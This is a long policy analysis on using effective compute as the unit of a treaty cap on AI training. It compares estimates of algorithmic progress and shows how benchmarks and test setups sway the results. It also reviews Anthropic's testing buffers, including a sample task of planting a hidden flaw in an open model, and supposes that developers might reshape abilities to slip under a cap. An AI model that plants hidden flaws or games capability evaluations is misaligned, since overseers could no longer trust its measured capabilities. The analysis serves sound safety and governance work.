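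Some evidence supports the second case. In experiments that hold the recipe fixed, *β* is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the study may overstate progress by a factor of nine. That factor applies to the growth rate, so a threefold yearly gain would become 1.13-fold. The gap could have other causes, and the 2024 study attributes it to the scale of the models in its data. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led that study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

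### The *k* and *b* method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, deals with part of this problem by estimating the effect of compute only among models that share a recipe. It describes each model by

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is the capability score, *F* is the training compute in FLOP, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the recipe. The calculation has four steps.

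1. Take a family of models with the same recipe and different amounts of compute, plot *C* against ln *F*, and use the slope as *k*. Three families had enough data, namely Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168.
2. Calculate *b* for every other model by subtracting *k* × ln *F* from its capability score.
3. Measure how fast *b* rises among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones. The answer was 0.297 units a year.
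4. Convert this into compute. A rise of 0.297 in *b* is worth as much as a rise of 0.297/0.168 in ln *F*, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the average *k*, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units.

The three families give quite different answers:

| Family | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
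|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. If compute explains less of the improvement, recipes must explain more, so *b* rises faster. A low *k* also makes each unit of *b* equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

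Other choices also change the estimate. If the trend follows the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate is 9-fold. If *k* is estimated from all models at once, it rises to 0.22 and the gain falls to 2.7-fold. This second version is biased because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and the slope mixes the two effects.

The method needs care even within a model family. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) points out that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. The larger models therefore got less text per parameter, which could make compute look less useful than it is. This may partly explain the low *k* for Llama 3.1, though nobody has shown that it does.

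### Applying the method to one model

The same formula gives the effective compute of a single model. Let the reference recipe have quality *b*₀ and let the new model have quality *b*₁ and raw compute *F*. The reference recipe matches it with compute *X* when

*k* × ln *X* + *b*₀ = *k* × ln *F* + *b*₁

so the multiplier is

*X*/*F* = exp((*b*₁ − *b*₀)/*k*)

The difference *b*₁ − *b*₀ is the new model's lead in capability over a reference model with equal compute. The next table converts several leads into effective compute using each family's *k*.

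| Lead at equal compute | *k* = 0.20 | *k* = 0.18 | *k* = 0.12 | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units | 4.5 | 5.3 | 12 | 0.4 orders of magnitude |
| 0.6 units | 20 | 28 | 150 | 0.9 orders of magnitude |
| 0.9 units | 90 | 150 | 1,800 | 1.3 orders of magnitude |

Recipes improve by about 0.3 units a year on the central estimate, so the rows correspond to references that are roughly one, two and three years old. The lead is the same in every column, and only the conversion rate between capability and compute differs.

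Suppose the treaty limits training to 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, and negotiators believe danger begins at 10^25, a margin of one order of magnitude. A developer's pilot runs beat the reference by 0.6 units. Evaluators who use a *k* of 0.20 calculate a multiplier of 20 and permit a training run of 5 × 10^22 raw FLOP. If the right *k* was 0.12, the finished model's effective compute is about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 1.35 below the danger level. With a margin of two orders of magnitude, a factor of 13.5 would remain.

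The reverse mistake is safe but restricts the developer more than necessary. If evaluators assume 0.12 when the true value is 0.20, they permit a run with less than a seventh of the compute the developer could have used within the limit.

Testing the model would reveal the first mistake, because the model would score higher than a reference model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but this test can only be done after the model has been trained. The comparison doesn't require a value of *k* if the states have done the reference run.

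At 0.3 units a year, the disagreement over *k* makes the multiplier uncertain by an order of magnitude after a little over two years, and by two orders in less than five. A newer reference would reduce this error by keeping the lead small. Errors in the capability score also matter, but less. An error of 0.1 units changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

All this assumes that old and new recipes have the same *k*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes that assumption because there was too little data to test it.

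### The published rates

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability differently, using the time horizon defined by the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. They estimate how much the horizon rises with compute within two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the historical trend, and subtract the growth in raw compute. The rest is algorithmic progress, at about 3.5-fold a year. This is encouragingly close to the older threefold figure, but the estimated effect of compute comes from only those two families, and the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

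The table below lists the main estimates. The last column shows how long the central rate would take to use up a margin of two orders of magnitude in raw FLOP.

| Source | Method | Yearly gain | Interval | Margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Formula fitted to pretraining results | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 4.2 years |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 (range across levels) | 1.7 years |
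| Scher | Overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 1.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | *k* and *b* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) | 2.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Cheapest model at each level, median | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range across levels) | 2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) | 1.5 years |
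| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | 3.7 years |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) | 10 years |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Overall judgement, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2 years |

The experiments have the narrowest interval, but it covers only the noise in those runs. It doesn't cover better tokenizers, the choice of recipe for each year, or gains that appear at larger scales. Patel and Han say their tuning of the recipes adds further error.

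For the 2024 study, the table shows Ho's current interval, which is based on updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. A negotiator who read only that would think the matter far more settled than it is.

Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of algorithmic progress of 3-fold to 4-fold a year, and argues that they agree by coincidence. Two concern the compute needed to train a model. The third concerns the compute needed to run one, and the post attributes that gain mostly to distillation.

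*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The pooling suits a study of how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, but only the training figure is relevant to a training cap.

Ho's judgement of tenfold a year is probably the best single number for planning, because Ho tried to include post-training and allowed for the faults of every method. Ho has little confidence in it, however, and says it could change from day to day. A treaty that relied on it would have to work at both 2-fold and 50-fold a year. Across that range, a hundredfold margin would last anywhere from 14 months to more than six years.

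### The gap in post-training

Almost all of these rates mainly describe pretraining, and the 2024 study covers nothing else. Later studies include some post-training because they test finished models, but developers rarely publish how much compute post-training took. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a model improved because its developer found a better method or used more compute.

Reasoning models make this worse, because the training total leaves out the compute they use while answering. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) excludes them from its main analysis for this reason. That makes sense for a study of training compute, but a cap signed now would have to deal with reasoning models.

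The missing part may be large. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. That gain came from one change in post-training, and the methods have improved since.

### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold efficiency gain each year would compound to about a millionfold gain after six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the recipes used to build models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and its design is recognisably similar, though it uses a different form of attention and a mixture of experts.

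Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the gain to data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend a great deal on this data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had over a billion dollars in revenue. Millidge thinks algorithms have contributed more lately, though, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and Muon, a newer optimiser.

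Patel and Han's experiments support this view, since data gave over three times as large a gain as the model recipe. Three features of their study limit how far the result generalizes. Their models were small, and small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to waste on bad text. They tested no synthetic data, which could raise data's share of the gain further. Their comparison begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to that architecture, which Gundlach and colleagues regard as the largest single gain.

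Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for the years up to 2023. They attribute most of the gain they can account for to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. But they didn't test data quality themselves, and they left an estimate of at most threefold from the literature out of their totals because they considered it too uncertain. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years and scales and each leaves out much of what the other measures.

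Ho thinks that both explanations contribute but that neither fully fits the evidence. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, which is some evidence against the data explanation. But models also improved over the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scaling up.

Effective compute counts both kinds of improvement, so the states don't have to settle the dispute to use the unit. But the dispute affects how evaluators should work. In the experiments above, inspectors who examined only a developer's code would have found the 3.7-fold gain and missed the 12-fold one.

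Gains from data may also be specific to a subject. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse on the everyday questions in OLMES than models trained on a small 2019 collection. The Pile models might well have done better on a test of law or programming.

### An average rate and a single model

The rates in the table are averages over many models. With enough data, researchers could in principle estimate such an average very precisely, but an evaluator still could not determine from it how efficient the next model will be. This matters because a cap applies to each model individually.

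Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much individual models vary. They analyzed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They explained each score by the model's compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remainder to the model itself. To convert any of these effects into a compute multiplier, they divided it by the effect of a tenfold increase in compute and raised ten to the result.

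Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Some of Microsoft's advantage may reflect its Phi models, which relied on synthetic data. The training total doesn't include the compute that went into the models that generated this data.

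The spread in efficiency between individual models matters most for a cap. After adjustment for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile among the main developers was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. So an evaluator who knew the average efficiency for each company and period would still often misjudge a particular model by a large factor.

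Part of the spread is real, since developers fine-tune and specialise their models differently, but some of it must come from bad data. For the large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's guesses about size and training text, though leaving those models out didn't change the overall pattern. Testing a finished model against the reference curve removes both problems, because its score already reflects the real differences and the comparison doesn't use its raw compute.

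Converting scores to compute remains a problem, as the study also shows. Among the main developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 for the smaller half and by 0.47 for the larger half. A model that answers 73% of questions correctly when the reference, at equal compute, answers 50% leads by one unit of log-odds. That lead corresponds to about 8 times the compute by the first slope and about 140 times by the second. These slopes come from different data and a different test than the *k* and *b* estimates, and they disagree even more than those estimates do.

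Before training, an evaluator has only averages and pilot runs. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, one model in ten is more than 6.4 times (the square root of 41) as efficient as the typical model from the same developer and period. A treaty body that issued permits based on averages would have to cut the permitted compute by that factor to keep nine models in ten under the limit. The cut would use up 0.8 of a safety margin of one order of magnitude.

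## How much the answer depends on the benchmark

Testing a finished model against the reference recipe's curve avoids many of the errors of relying on averages. But the evaluators still have to choose a benchmark, and the same two models can have very different efficiency multipliers on different benchmarks.

### One pair of models, several multipliers

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, illustrates the problem. Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared it with GPT-4o in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They estimated o1's effective compute from an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. The multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It was roughly 10 for early reasoning models on two mathematics tests, MATH and Mock AIME.

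OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing, which makes the multiplier for those tasks about 1. About a tenth of Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no gain from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, though they found exceptions.

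Their figures are rough. The later GPT models on the curve had better recipes as well as more compute, so the curve is steeper than it would be for a single recipe, and the true gains may be larger. Also, nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain that o1 started from GPT-4o.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately produced a far larger gap. They trained Transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text in which a classifier had marked the medical tokens. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. They then calculated how much compute a model trained on the unfiltered text would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical articles. For the largest model, this was less than a 7,000th of the compute they had used. By the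 Chinchilla rule, that run took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so a model trained on the unfiltered text would need less than 6 × 10^16 FLOP to match it on medical text.

The filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, but it did about as well as the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions about biology, other sciences and the humanities.

| Models compared | Test | Efficiency multiplier | Source |
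|---|---|---|---|
| o1-high and GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | about 9 | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview and GPT-4o | Personal writing and editing | about 1 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mock AIME | 4 times the multiplier on GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI |
| Minerva and the model it started from | Two mathematics tests | 1.2 million on one, 6 on the other | Davidson and colleagues |
| Filtered and unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter models | Loss on medical text | below 1/7,000 | Rathi and Radford |
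| The same filtered and unfiltered models | Questions on biology and other subjects | about 1 | Rathi and Radford |

Suppose a treaty limits effective compute to 10^25 FLOP, and a developer trains a reasoning model with 2 × 10^24 raw FLOP. If its gains resemble o1's, its effective compute is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a mathematics test and 2 × 10^24 on a writing test, so the model breaks the limit only if it is measured on the mathematics test.

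A multiplier from a single well-known test is therefore hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. Both models used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho estimates the gain at 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which compounds to roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over the five years. Models can do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work, and Ho thinks this should make people slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

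### Prediction loss and single benchmarks

Prediction loss on a fixed set of texts looks like the most neutral measure. It improves smoothly with compute and gives meaningful results even for small models. It has no maximum score for models to reach, although the differences between models become small as their loss approaches its floor.

A model can lower its loss by knowing whatever is in the texts it is tested on. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge guesses that Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023, would easily beat the much newer Qwen3 at knowing obscure forum posts from 2008 or the changing patterns of internet spam. Almost nobody wants a model for that, and developers now filter such text out. If a treaty used loss on raw web pages as its benchmark, a better recipe might therefore get a multiplier below 1. Loss also leaves out reasoning, because the model has to predict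 each token directly and gets no time to work on a problem, so much of o1's advantage would disappear.

Single benchmarks come closer to measuring the abilities people care about, but each can tell models apart only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-3 is far more capable. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and its successor o3 would probably both get nearly everything right. Errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a treaty that named a single benchmark would soon have to replace it.

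Published rates of algorithmic progress may also differ partly because they use different measures. The threefold yearly figure comes from loss, the sixfold from a capability index, and the 3.5-fold from the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Building a capability index

In a capability index, easy benchmarks can separate weak models and hard ones can separate strong models. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed from the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

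score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but WeirdML can separate models over a wider range of the index.

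A computer program estimates *C*, *D* and *α* together from the known scores, looking for values that predict those scores well. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When some models have taken both of two benchmarks, the program can compare the benchmarks' difficulty and put models that took only one of them on the same scale. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

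The index's scale is partly arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points may not mean the same thing at different levels. Effective compute largely avoids this problem, because stretching part of the scale would also stretch the reference recipe's scores, and a new model would still match the same reference run. The spacing of scores matters only when evaluators extrapolate or use a fixed conversion rate such as *k*.

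The choice of benchmarks matters more. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which are reasonable criteria for following commercial progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. When they repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, frontier capability still rose by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. This is good evidence that the average trend is robust, but much weaker evidence about one specialised model or a set of benchmarks chosen to favour it.

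The index also gives benchmarks different weights that nobody chose. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, its influence on a model's estimated capability grows with the square of its slope. For a model at about 145, ARC-AGI would therefore count about seven times as much as WeirdML if their scores were equally noisy. This makes sense statistically because a steeper benchmark locates the model more precisely, but a negotiator might not agree that puzzles matter seven times as much as machine-learning tasks.

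Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. Suppose a model's coding score corresponds to a capability of 2.4 on the paper's original scale, and its mathematics score to 2.0. If the two tests have equal slopes and the scores are near the middle of the range, the fitted capability is about 2.2. Splitting the coding test raises the fitted capability to (2.4 + 2.4 + 2.0)/3, or about 2.27. With the paper's average *k*, the model's effective compute rises by about half, assuming that the reference recipe is equally good at both subjects.

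Epoch AI also refits the index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Refitting is sensible for research, but it could push a model over a legal limit months after release. A treaty would have to freeze the benchmarks, their difficulties and their slopes along with the reference recipe.

### More than one kind of ability

A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The largest component explained about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark it relied on, so Burnham interprets it as general capability.

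The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Burnham called it "Claudiness". The prediction errors in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* follow a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its index value predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models do worse than predicted at working out where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse.

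The share of coding tests in the general index would therefore make a limit on that index somewhat stricter for some companies and looser for others, so their governments would have a reason to bargain over which tests it includes.

Separate scores for separate skills might help. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), with axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores withheld from the fit. But only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and the fit settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently. Other studies also disagree about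 how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three and another that found only one.

Four axes would also give four values for effective compute, and the states would still have to decide which one the limit applied to.

### Test conditions

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard setup passes on only the notes the model keeps. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapted setup also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

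An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when OpenAI turned on the same two features (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The index formula can make such differences very large. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, going from 62.7% to 99.9% would correspond to about 30 index points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A score of exactly 100% corresponds to no finite capability. Epoch AI's current method limits this effect by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9% and by fitting many benchmarks together.

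The time a model gets to think matters just as much. Toby Ord separated the benefit of reasoning training at a fixed amount of thinking from the benefit of thinking for longer. Longer thinking accounted for 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond and 92% on Mock AIME. Ho and Berg, who measured the gain as a compute multiplier instead of in percentage points, attributed about half of it to each in the Claude models. If a treaty's tests allowed only short answers, the measured multiplier for a reasoning model would therefore be much smaller, by an amount that depends on the test.

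A fixed setup allows a fair comparison with the reference recipe, but it may miss abilities that users will get from the model in practice. The best available setup is closer to the real risk, but an old reference model may have no hidden reasoning for the software to preserve. Part of the multiplier would then come from software that anyone could write after training. If the limit is meant to prevent dangerous abilities, the higher score is safer to use, provided that the evaluators also give the reference models the best setup those models can use.

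### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a benchmark score without cheating and without making the model more capable in general. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on the test itself, which is malpractice, from training on the kind of task it contains. For example, the Qwen developers included instruction data in pretraining, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their mix of training data partly based on which mix did best on benchmarks.

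The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the accuracy *A* with

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N* + *r*

where *C* is pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. (This *α* is the benefit of compute, unlike the slope in the capability index.) The newer models' lead at equal compute, *θ*, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

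Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a lead of about the original size, which supports the explanation that the newer ones had simply practiced more.

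The formula also implies that, above the point where scores start to rise, an older model needs exp(*θ*/*α*) times as much compute to match a newer one (with natural logarithms). This efficiency multiplier falls to about 1 when *θ* falls to about zero. On these two tests, almost all of the apparent efficiency gain came from preparation that an older model could receive afterwards with little compute.

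Newer recipes may still have had advantages that these two tests did not detect, and the models predate the spread of reasoning training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a test for a related effect across recent benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers report publicly than on those they do not. That difference would equal a factor of two in compute at the average *k*, but it could be due to chance.

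A treaty could usefully require evaluators to fine-tune both the reference models and the new model before the test. This would keep a developer's preparation for the test from counting as a better training recipe. Fine-tuning also makes performance at large scale easier to predict from small models, because scores on tests such as MMLU start to rise at lower compute. However, evaluators would need a good deal of suitable practice material, which may not exist or may belong to the developer. Testing for dangerous skills this way would also mean training models in those skills, so the evaluators would need very good security.

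### The ability that the margin should measure

A safety margin is useful only if it measures distance from the danger the states fear. If that danger is a system that can run AI research by itself, a broad index with many long practical tasks is probably the closest available measure. But a general index could miss the most important change if the states fear cyberattacks or biological weapons.

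The general Epoch index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI's indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can show that a model is unusually good in one field, but not whether that field is advancing faster than general ability over the long run, because Epoch AI rescales them all to rise at the same overall pace. A treaty body would need to know whether cyber ability was advancing faster to tell whether a margin in general effective compute also protected it against cyberattacks.

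A small difference between the indexes can mean a large difference in effective compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Five points are about 0.2 units on the original scale, so the model's effective compute would be roughly three times as high by the mathematics index as by the general one. The same gap in cybersecurity would use up half an order of magnitude of the margin without appearing in the general index.

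Few tests measure dangerous abilities directly, and their makers often keep the questions secret, because publishing them could help an attacker and would let developers train on the answers. Small models may also score no better than chance on them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability. A reference curve for a bioweapons test might stay flat until the training runs were large and the reference models themselves were hazardous.

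The strongest models have the opposite problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on it, and that on another test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Because Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, that test can't measure any improvement beyond that level, while ExploitGym still can.

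A high score can also be hard to interpret. On WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons, the best model scored 81% in chemistry, while human experts scored 43%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab thinks this reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. The people enforcing a treaty could convert the score into effective compute and still not know how close the model was to helping someone build a weapon.

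### How far correlated scores help

Defenders of a general index can reply that models good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median is still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. An index can also predict results outside its own tests. The one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The same pattern seems to hold for dangerous knowledge, since WMDP falls on the same axis as ordinary science tests in the four-axis index.

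This correlation is a good reason to expect that a large rise in general capability will bring a rise in dangerous capability. It is weaker support for an exact conversion between the two, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models. Two tests could rank every model in the same order even if a new training recipe produced a tenfold gain on one and a twofold gain on the other.

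The correlations also depend on comparing very different models. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks whose results span a long period. A cap would narrow the range of training compute, and inspectors would mostly compare models close to the limit. Among such similar models, strengths in particular subjects would matter more, so the correlation would probably be lower.

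Burnham offers two explanations for why scores rise together. Perhaps there is one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything. Or perhaps developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Burnham considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation.

The difference matters a great deal for a treaty because, if developers' priorities produce the correlation, a limit on the general index would give them a reason to change those priorities. Rathi and Radford have shown that a developer can remove medical ability while leaving other subjects almost untouched. A developer at the limit might similarly remove ability in subjects that count towards the index but bring in little money, and improve at hacking instead. Its general effective compute would stay the same, even without deliberate underperformance on the tests.

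## What happened when AI companies used the unit

No treaty has used effective compute, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted it in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about dangerous capabilities, used the unit to define a safety margin and a testing schedule. The company dropped the margin after 13 months and the schedule 16 months after that. The reasons matter for a treaty because Anthropic knew its own training recipes and could test its models whenever it liked, advantages that no inspector would have.

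### A fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It promised to pause training before a model reached the next level unless the security measures for that level were in place, so it had to notice dangerous abilities early. But models come in discrete sizes, so a new one can be well past a level. Thorough tests also take time, and training may continue while they run.

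To solve this, Anthropic planned to test each model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which real danger began. This buffer served the same purpose as the margin in a treaty.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval. Suppose danger begins at an effective compute of *D*, and a sixfold buffer sets the test trigger at *D*/6. In the worst case, evaluators test a model just before it reaches *D*/6 and find nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at about two-thirds of *D*, which leaves the evaluators a factor of 1.5 in which to finish their work before the model reaches the danger level. In general, with a buffer of *B* and an interval of *I*, the remaining factor is *B*/*I*.

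A factor of 1.5 is a small margin, since a run that took 60 days to reach two-thirds of *D* would, at the same speed, reach *D* 30 days later. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need a twofold interval, which would leave a factor of 3. OpenAI set a twofold interval between tests from the start, in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. It planned to track this with measures such as prediction loss on a test set. This is the same idea as a reference recipe, but Anthropic's policy did not specify which old techniques the recipe contained. Because loss does not reflect much of what fine-tuning and tools add, Anthropic also promised a new round of tests every three months.

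The size of the buffer affected what happened after an alarm. If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If Anthropic found that the tests had triggered too early, with more than a sixfold buffer, and that the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests and resume training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the parameters and consider deleting them.

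### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Anthropic had to turn its sixfold buffer into a pass mark on a test. For autonomous abilities, it listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding a hidden flaw to an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic called 50% a conservative threshold that implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting it to a factor of six.

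A calculation would need to show how quickly the pass rate rises with compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that real danger begins when a model passes 90% of such tasks. Going from 50% to 90% raises the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 2.2. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* to the log-odds, the buffer is

10^(2.2/*s*).

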